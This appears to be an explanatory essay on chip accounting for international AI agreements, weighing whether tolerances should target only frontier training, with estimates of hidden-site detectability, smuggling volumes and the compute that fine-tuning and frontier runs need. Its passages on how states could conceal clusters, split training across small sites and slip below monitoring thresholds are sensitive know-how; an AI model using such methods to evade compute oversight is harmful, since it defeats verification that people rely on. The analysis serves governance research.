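# Should chip accounting target only frontier AI development and leave misuse to other controls?

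## Chip accounting, its tolerance and the case for a frontier-only target

Chip accounting means keeping and checking a record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. Researchers have proposed it as the foundation of an international agreement to limit AI development, because chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, unlike data and algorithms. No such agreement is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes, all of them proposals.

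Chip accounting will always miss some chips because of smuggling, concealment or error. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on a tolerance, which is the number of chips that can go missing before they treat the gap as a possible violation. Frontier-only accounting would base the tolerance solely on how many chips it takes to build AI systems more capable than any that exist, and would leave the harmful use of existing systems to other controls.

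### What the accounts would record

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The category has no exact boundary, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows the criteria of US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the seller markets it for data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

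People think these chips can be counted mainly because few firms can make them. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) estimated that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that print their finest features.

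Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could track a chip through its life, mostly with methods from nuclear inspection. Each state would declare to an international body the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and do the same for the machines that make such chips. The chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. At the factory, instruments on the machines would log output, monitors at the gates would check for undeclared shipments, and purchase records would show whether the plant was buying more material than its declared output required. Cameras and GPS devices would monitor chips in transit. At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared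 list and ask the operator to show them those chips. At the end of a chip's life, inspectors would watch its destruction, or the owner would store it until it was obsolete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

That procedure works for new chips, but millions of others left the factory before any agreement existed. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that accounting for these older chips would have to start with what each state declares on joining, followed by a search for undeclared chips. If new chips were tracked reliably, the search would be needed only at the start.

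Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable. They advise against relying on a count of data centres, partly because more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to non-AI work. Inspectors would therefore spend most of their time in facilities irrelevant to AI, some of which run classified government networks.

### Why the count needs a tolerance

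Analysts can use public sources to trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are somewhere in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

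Epoch AI draws on the case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites came to the equivalent of about 86,000. Accounts of what happened to the other 50,000 are still only allegations. The American agency that polices chip exports is poorly equipped to find out. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes it as struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

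These figures come from a world without declarations or inspection rights. An agreement that brought both would narrow the gaps a good deal but not close them, because inspectors cannot examine every chip and must sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the list is missing and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they select at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so a 90 per cent chance requires roughly 2.3/*f* checks. Baker calculates that, with a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion chips, catching a violation involving 100,000 of them would take about 58,000 checks a year. Tightening the tolerance tenfold, to 10,000 chips, would require ten times as many checks, or about 580,000 a year.

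Small discrepancies also add up. A cheat could take a few chips from the factory, a few in transit and a few more from a data centre, while staying within the margin of error at each stage. Baker notes that the margin at each stage therefore has to be smaller than the one the agreement accepts overall.

How much certainty is enough is partly a political matter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) notes that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. It imagines a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and says that how much the other party should worry about the remaining 20 per cent depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

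Nuclear inspectors handle the same problem with the "significant quantity", which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would mean inspecting about twice as often, which would affect budgets. The US Department of Energy already uses 4 kilograms for its own purposes because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

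Chip accounting involves three quantities. The significant quantity is the number of chips that would matter if someone diverted them. The detection floor is the smallest number of hidden chips that verification can find with reasonable confidence. The tolerance is the number the parties agree to let pass. Arms-control negotiators consider verification adequate when inspectors can detect any violation large enough to matter in time for the other side to respond. This requires a tolerance no lower than the detection floor and below the significant quantity. Plutonium has one feared use that everyone has in mind, while AI chips have several that differ enormously in how many chips they require.

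### What people do with the chips

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers a developer adjusts during training to improve the model's performance. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the developer sets the weights from scratch using a vast body of data. Analysts measure the size of a pretraining run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computing power, to give it a skill or change its behaviour. Much of the literature uses the broader term post-training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs.

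Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model or run it on their own hardware without the developer's knowledge and without paying for pretraining.

One danger is frontier advancement, which means building systems more capable than any that exist. Some people fear that such systems could escape human control or upset the balance of power between states. The other is misuse, which means deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. A model that already exists may be enough for misuse.

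### The argument for a frontier-only target

The case for setting the tolerance by frontier advancement alone has five premises.

1. Accounting cannot find small hidden quantities of chips. Below some size, a concealed installation is hard to tell from an ordinary building, and a shortfall in the books is hard to tell from a mistake.
2. Fine-tuning and much misuse need only small quantities. A person who already has a capable model's weights has inherited the expensive part of the work.
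3. Frontier advancement needs large quantities. A developer who wants to go beyond the best existing systems has to assemble computing power on an industrial scale, wherever the chips stand.
4. Other controls can handle misuse. Weight security prevents the theft or leak of a model's weights. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and identity checks, limit what customers can do with a model that a provider runs. Domain defences, such as the screening of DNA orders or the patching of software, protect the target whatever model the attacker uses.
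5. Extending accounting to small quantities costs more than it gains. Inspectors would have to enter many more premises, learn more about what happens there and chase many more false alarms.

On this view, the parties should therefore set the tolerance just below the number of chips needed to advance the frontier, and should not tighten it to address misuse.

Let *D* be the detection floor, *M* the number of chips that misuse needs and *F* the number that frontier advancement needs. The first three premises together amount to *M* < *D* < *F*. Inspectors can enforce a tolerance *T* only if it is at least *D*, and the tolerance guards against frontier advancement only if it is below *F*, so the workable range is *D* ≤ *T* < *F*. Because *M* is below this range, no enforceable tolerance guards against misuse. If better algorithms reduced *F* to *D*, no workable tolerance would remain, and accounting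 would fail to guard even against frontier advancement.

The importance of the last two premises depends on whether the detection floor, *D*, can be lowered. If it can't, accounting is no help against small-scale misuse even where the other controls are poor, so the argument hardly needs to show that they are good. If more inspectors or better instruments could bring *D* below *M*, the parties could choose to target misuse too, and the case for a frontier-only target would depend on how well the other controls work and what the extra inspection costs.

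The main objection is that governments and voters may see an agreement that openly accepts thousands of missing chips as a licence to cheat. They may then stop supporting or obeying it, even if nobody could build a frontier system with those chips.

### Where published proposals draw the line

The idea of exempting small users predates most of the treaty proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists excluding small-scale AI computing as one of five principles for keeping controls on computing power from doing harm. Its rationale is that the computing resources frontier systems need are out of reach for almost everyone and fairly easy to distinguish from other uses without intrusive inspection.

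*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months under one entity's control, even if the chips are spread across many locations. Baker and colleagues base the scale on what near-frontier development requires, so the threshold rises as the industry grows, and they suggest that a practical limit might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. They exclude smaller uses because checking them would mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and because methods that rely on sampling may not be able to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They add that the narrow scope may also protect against government overreach.

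Baker and colleagues' scope overlaps with frontier-only accounting but also covers mass deployment, so a state running an existing model on thousands of chips for months would fall under it. They concede that this leaves a gap, because frontier models may be dangerous even when deployed on a small scale. They think two of their six layers of verification, security features inside the chips and taps on the network between them, might detect such small deployments. Whistleblowers and interviews probably would not, since a small deployment needs few people, and power meters and similar sensors would miss it because it falls within their margin of error.

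Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must also cover small data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the same possibility as an objection to proposals that rely on large, visible clusters, since a developer could split a frontier-scale operation into units that each fall below the monitoring threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) acknowledges that broader monitoring would be more intrusive than a check for large training runs, because the monitor would have to learn what the computing was for, but expects some broader form to become necessary.

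*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), led by Scher, proposes the strictest limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten list its monitoring threshold as 16 H100s. Two other proposals in their comparison would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Scher's proposal relies heavily on sales records, on the reasoning that even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

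Scher and Thiergart had earlier declined to name a single number. In an appendix on what computing power needs monitoring, they say the answer depends on which activity is dangerous. The easy case is when no dangerous model exists yet and anyone who wants one must start with pretraining, because monitors can then concentrate on very large quantities of chips. If existing models are broadly capable but lack some dangerous skill, the risk may come from fine-tuning. If a dangerous model is already available for download or through a public service, monitors may have to watch inference, which small models can do on a laptop.

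The number also changes over time. Scher and Thiergart used estimates in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. But they also describe a "performance effect", in which the same improvements help those with the most chips, who may therefore stay ahead. An agreement concerned only with the highest capabilities at any given moment might then need to watch only the largest users, while one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would have to watch ever smaller ones.

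Distributed training complicates both. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites of 5,000 each, and Scher and Thiergart think a state bent on cheating would willingly pay 30 per cent more to hide it. They expect that monitors will have to cover much more computing power over time. They acknowledge the harm to privacy and military secrecy, but expect the danger of the AI activities themselves to outweigh it in most cases.

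## How small a hidden quantity of chips accounting can detect

The first premise of the frontier-only argument is that accounting cannot find small hidden quantities of chips. How far that holds depends on how the chips went missing. An owner may not declare some chips when the agreement begins, or someone may later divert declared chips in transit or remove them from a data centre. Honest mistakes can also make declared chips appear to be missing, for instance when an inspector misreads a serial number or an operator scraps a dead chip and forgets to report it.

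Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an agreement into three tasks: stopping operators of monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the monitored system, and finding chips already outside it. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as quantities shrink. Stopping rule-breaking at monitored sites concerns what the chips do, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls "correctness". The tolerance concerns what Parshall calls "completeness", meaning that the record includes every chip that matters.

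### Counting chips and measuring plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for chip accounting, but some of their hardest problems come from the nuclear material itself. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then flows through tanks and pipes as a solution. Inspectors cannot count a solution, so they measure volumes and concentrations, each with some error, then compare what went in with what came out plus what is still in the tanks. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it is rarely exactly zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted.

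Inspectors therefore need a rule for when to raise the alarm. A common standard accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real loss. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), a plant that has lost nothing will show an apparent loss above 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time, so inspectors set the alarm at that level. A thief who took 1.645σ would still have an even chance of escaping, because the errors are as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. The true loss must be another 1.645σ higher, at about 3.3σ, for the alarm to go off 95 per cent of the time.

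For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a σ of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, the smallest loss that meets the standard is 264 kilograms, which is 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons.

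Chips are solid objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can identify which ones are missing, unlike a missing gram of dissolved plutonium. For example, an inspector who finds 7,998 of the 8,000 chips on a list can ask the operator about the specific two that are missing.

Mistaken entries still limit how small a shortfall inspectors can detect. Suppose each of 20 million entries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly showing a chip as missing. Inspectors should then expect about 20,000 such entries. If the mistakes are independent and inspectors know the error rate exactly, the total will have a σ of only about 141, so under the 3.3σ rule they could detect a real shortfall of about 470 chips. If their estimate of the error rate has a σ of a tenth of its value, the uncertainty is 2,000 chips and the smallest detectable shortfall rises to about 6,600. Inspectors can lower it again by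 following up the doubtful entries one at a time, though this is slow.

Good bookkeeping rules reduce the number of doubtful entries. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty body certifies its destruction, so an operator cannot explain missing chips by saying they failed. States would also give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, so inspectors would know which chips should be in transit.

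### What small error rates leave missing

When the stock of chips is very large, even a very small share of it is a lot of chips. The figures below are for a stock of 20 million.

| Share of the stock unaccounted for | Chips missing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Less than 0.00008% | Fewer than 16 |

The last row corresponds to the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Inspectors can't tell whether missing chips are scattered or in one place, so they can rule out a hidden cluster of 16 only if fewer than 16 chips are missing worldwide. The accounts would have to be wrong about fewer than one chip in 1.25 million. By Parshall's figures, one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips equals about 18 H100s, so a single missing server would exceed the threshold.

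Random checks could not provide that assurance. If 16 of the 20 million chips on a list were missing, inspectors would need about 2.9 million checks, by the sampling formula given earlier, for a 90 per cent chance of selecting even one of them. Sampling also cannot find chips that nobody declared, because inspectors select only from the list.

### The stock that exists before an agreement

The undeclared part of the starting stock therefore probably accounts for most of the tolerance, and public evidence about that stock is patchy. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 15.7 million chips traced to an owner out of 20.2 million, come from the research group Epoch AI. They write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world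 total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so one of Google's latest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company are not all hidden. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and it groups all Chinese buyers together. Its *Methodology* attributes roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power to owners it does not list, and suggests that smaller cloud companies may hold most of it. Many of these would presumably declare their chips if the law required it.

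The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the chips Google designs for itself at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range whose width of 1.4 million is about twice the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China. The ownership figures leave out Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Declarations with serial numbers would remove most of this uncertainty for owners who report truthfully.

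For those who don't, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 per cent of the world's stock. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to locate and inventory the rest of their chip clusters and move them into monitored sites.

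### How large a hidden site has to be before someone notices

Inspectors have to search for whatever the declarations leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Outward signs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | High |
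| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

Cooling is the main reason a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is harder to detect than one with 10,000. The larger site fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off around 10 megawatts of heat, and equipment that can remove that much heat is normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers that many businesses have.

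Electricity use also becomes a weaker sign of hidden chips as their number falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many sites, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw as much power. A site with 100 chips uses no more power than many mid-size businesses, of which the United States alone has millions.

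Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that. In their limitations section, they say this number rests on a single piece of open research, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because there were no examples between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, we can't tell from the test where in that range detection fails, and the smallest detectable site might be nearer 3,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

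Converting megawatts to chips adds some uncertainty too. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100. Parshall estimates about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 6,200 H100s. With the most efficient newer servers in Parshall's comparison, the same site could hold about 10,700 H100-equivalents. If satellites can find only sites above a certain power, more computing will fit below that limit as chips become more efficient.

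Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates worse. An operator can suppress many of a site's outward signs or disguise it, and can keep it out of public documents. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide, and they describe the range as very uncertain and the subject as under-investigated. Informants may be the best remaining source, but small sites employ few people and leave few records.

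### What electricity records could add

Other evidence suggests that governments could find much smaller sites on their own territory. Parshall considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the draft treaty's threshold. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, so it is very unlikely to be in a home. If it has its own commercial meter, its steady consumption reveals it. Most businesses close at night and use on average about half of their peak demand, while a training cluster constantly runs close to its peak.

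*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. Parshall provides partial evidence on false alarms for the simpler test of steady consumption. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a similarly flat profile. If the same rate held for the 492,000 American buildings of that size in a national energy model, the test would flag about 3,700. In the model itself, only about eight buildings have such a flat profile. Inspectors could visit all the flagged buildings under either estimate.

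Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster uses. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each, by Parshall's estimate. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, though some continued.

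A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user would escape this test, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide a 16-chip cluster. Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 130 such clusters. Inspectors would then need fewer than 3,000 random visits a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming they always recognise a cluster. For the same chance of finding a single 16-chip cluster, they would need about 112,000 visits a year. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching a large project split across many small clusters than at catching someone who needs only one.

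This method depends on trustworthy electricity data. Parshall assumes that a government can rely on its own grid's meters, and excludes sites that generate their own power. In an international agreement, the government that controls the meters may be the suspected violator. The method would help foreign inspectors only if they could check the data, so it lowers the smallest detectable quantity of hidden chips far more for private violators than for states.

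### Chips that go missing after sale

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can disappear when nobody tracks them after sale. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first started with indictments and press reports, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate channels. Epoch AI discounted these reports for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two produced the central estimate of 660,000 given earlier.

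The range around that estimate is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive for the numbers at a hearing on 3 December 2026. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions that remain open.

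Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents represents about 466,000 physical chips, because many of them are faster than an H100. For the same reason, the 50,000 chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's sites equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggling estimate and the world total are both in H100-equivalents, so they can be compared directly. But adding the smuggled chips to the 4.5 million untraced ones would be a mistake. Epoch AI believes that most of the smuggled chips passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so the untraced stock probably already includes them.

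Two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme allegedly run by employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. The smallest case on Epoch AI's list involves a student with six chips. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips within about six months, and trade records of 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Documents can expose quantities far smaller than a satellite could find, but only when someone leaves a record. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

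An agreement should do better than this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls do not themselves give anyone a way to detect diversion. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare its chips and police its own market.

Location verification could narrow the gap further by checking where chips are after they are sold. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed five groups of methods with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to make a round trip between a chip and a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than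 light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had already judged such methods much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough to enforce export controls.

Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. But Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. One is that the chip proves its identity with a secret key, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead, and they correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. Even a perfect system would show only roughly where a chip is, and only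 while the chip responds. If it stops responding, inspectors learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

The best reply to the first premise is that it does not apply to chips made after an agreement begins. Inspectors can record each of these chips at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre, so they do not have to search for hidden ones. Because they check chips one at a time, the method works the same way whether the concern is 100,000 missing chips or 16. Koopmanschap and Barten call this kind of tracking "threshold-agnostic" in principle. If it failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Scher and Thiergart would add documented custody of components along the supply chain and audits of factory inventories, to prevent anyone from diverting chips before the record begins.

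Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the fewer chips a thief needs, the easier it is to steal enough of them in transit. Chip accounting would reveal the theft but would not recover the chips. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and they expect that any future one would be easier to find than the small data centres it would supply.

Factory tracking also does not account for chips made before it began. As tracked production grows, these untracked chips become a smaller share of the world's stock, but a tolerance has to cover their absolute number, which falls only as they wear out or are found. Each year without an agreement adds a large new batch of chips that inspectors will later have to search for. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

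## How much compute fine-tuning, misuse and frontier training need

Open research can find hidden sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only larger ones if the owner works hard to conceal them. The second premise of the frontier-only argument is that fine-tuning and much misuse need fewer chips than this, and the third is that advancing the frontier needs more. Simple arithmetic shows how many chips each activity needs.

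### From operations to chips

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, a chip multiplies each of the model's parameters (or weights) by a number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per parameter mean that inference takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token. In training, the chip must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter for each token. A training run therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formulas count only these "active" parameters.

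An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One chip can do that in less than two days.

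In practice, one chip could not do it alone, because the model would not fit in its memory. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so just loading the model would take three chips. Adjusting every parameter takes several times as much memory, although methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less. The largest open-weight models need more chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, holding the model in memory would take 18 H100s, slightly more than the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them would be enough.

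Chips are less efficient when generating text because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At 10 per cent of its peak speed, one H100's worth of computing power produces about 500 tokens a second from the same 100-billion-parameter model, or 43 million a day.

### Training runs and the detection floor

The same assumptions give the number of chips needed for a training run of any size. The last column of the table uses the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from published proposals.

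| Training run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | H100s for a year | Use in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 1 | Scher's draft treaty starts monitoring here |
| 10²³ | 32 | 8 | The draft treaty bans post-training above this |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 79 | The draft treaty bans training above this |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 790 | One proposal bans training above this, and two require a licence |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 7,900 | None |
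| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 79,000 | Two proposals ban training above this |

A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is about 30 times the draft treaty's training limit and three times the 10²⁵ FLOP limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Searching for hidden sites therefore cannot enforce either limit, so both proposals would have to rely on declarations, sales records and the tracking of new chips.

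The 90-day assumption matters a great deal because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is well above the floor if it must finish in 90 days, but below it if the developer can wait a year. Developers have already been lengthening their runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A company that trains for too long risks being overtaken by competitors with better chips and methods, though this might matter less to a secret state project with no product to sell.

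The chip counts in the table also depend on numerical precision. Parshall's estimate that 130 clusters of 16 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ run in two years implies nearly twice the per-chip speed assumed here. An H100 could reach that speed with 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly halve every count.

Fine-tuning can also require a lot of compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined three families of fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original training compute in every case. They say it usually improves particular skills without adding much general ability. They estimate that it improves general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original compute. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, fine-tuning on that scale would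 occupy about 4,600 H100s for 90 days.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a large model as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That much computing would need about 9,600 H100s for 90 days, almost exactly the detection floor. The second premise therefore holds for narrow fine-tuning, which takes a handful of chips, but it may not hold when a developer wants a generally better model, because that may take thousands.

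### How much computing frontier models use

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take 160,000 H100s for 90 days, and a site with that many chips would be hard to hide. If all frontier models needed that much compute, the third premise would hold.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used. Epoch AI, for example, had estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the earlier Claude Opus 4, though it labelled the estimate speculative.

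Ten thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of these Claude models took. A site at the edge of detection could therefore supply enough compute for a model at or near the 2026 frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and pointed out that Anthropic's figures include post-training.

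Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require about 96,000 H100s for 90 days.

A frontier project would probably need more chips than its final training run uses, because developers also run experiments to find out what to train and how. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held just under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy less than 1 per cent of them. Much of the rest serves customers, but a hidden project that had to discover Anthropic's methods for itself would also need chips for research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*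 (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less skilled developer might need more chips for the same result.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own could miss some capable models, and since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. This threshold is for domestic regulation, where companies report their own training runs. An international agreement that adopted it would forbid or license runs that need only 3,200 chips for 90 days, and inspectors could not expect to find such runs if someone hid them.

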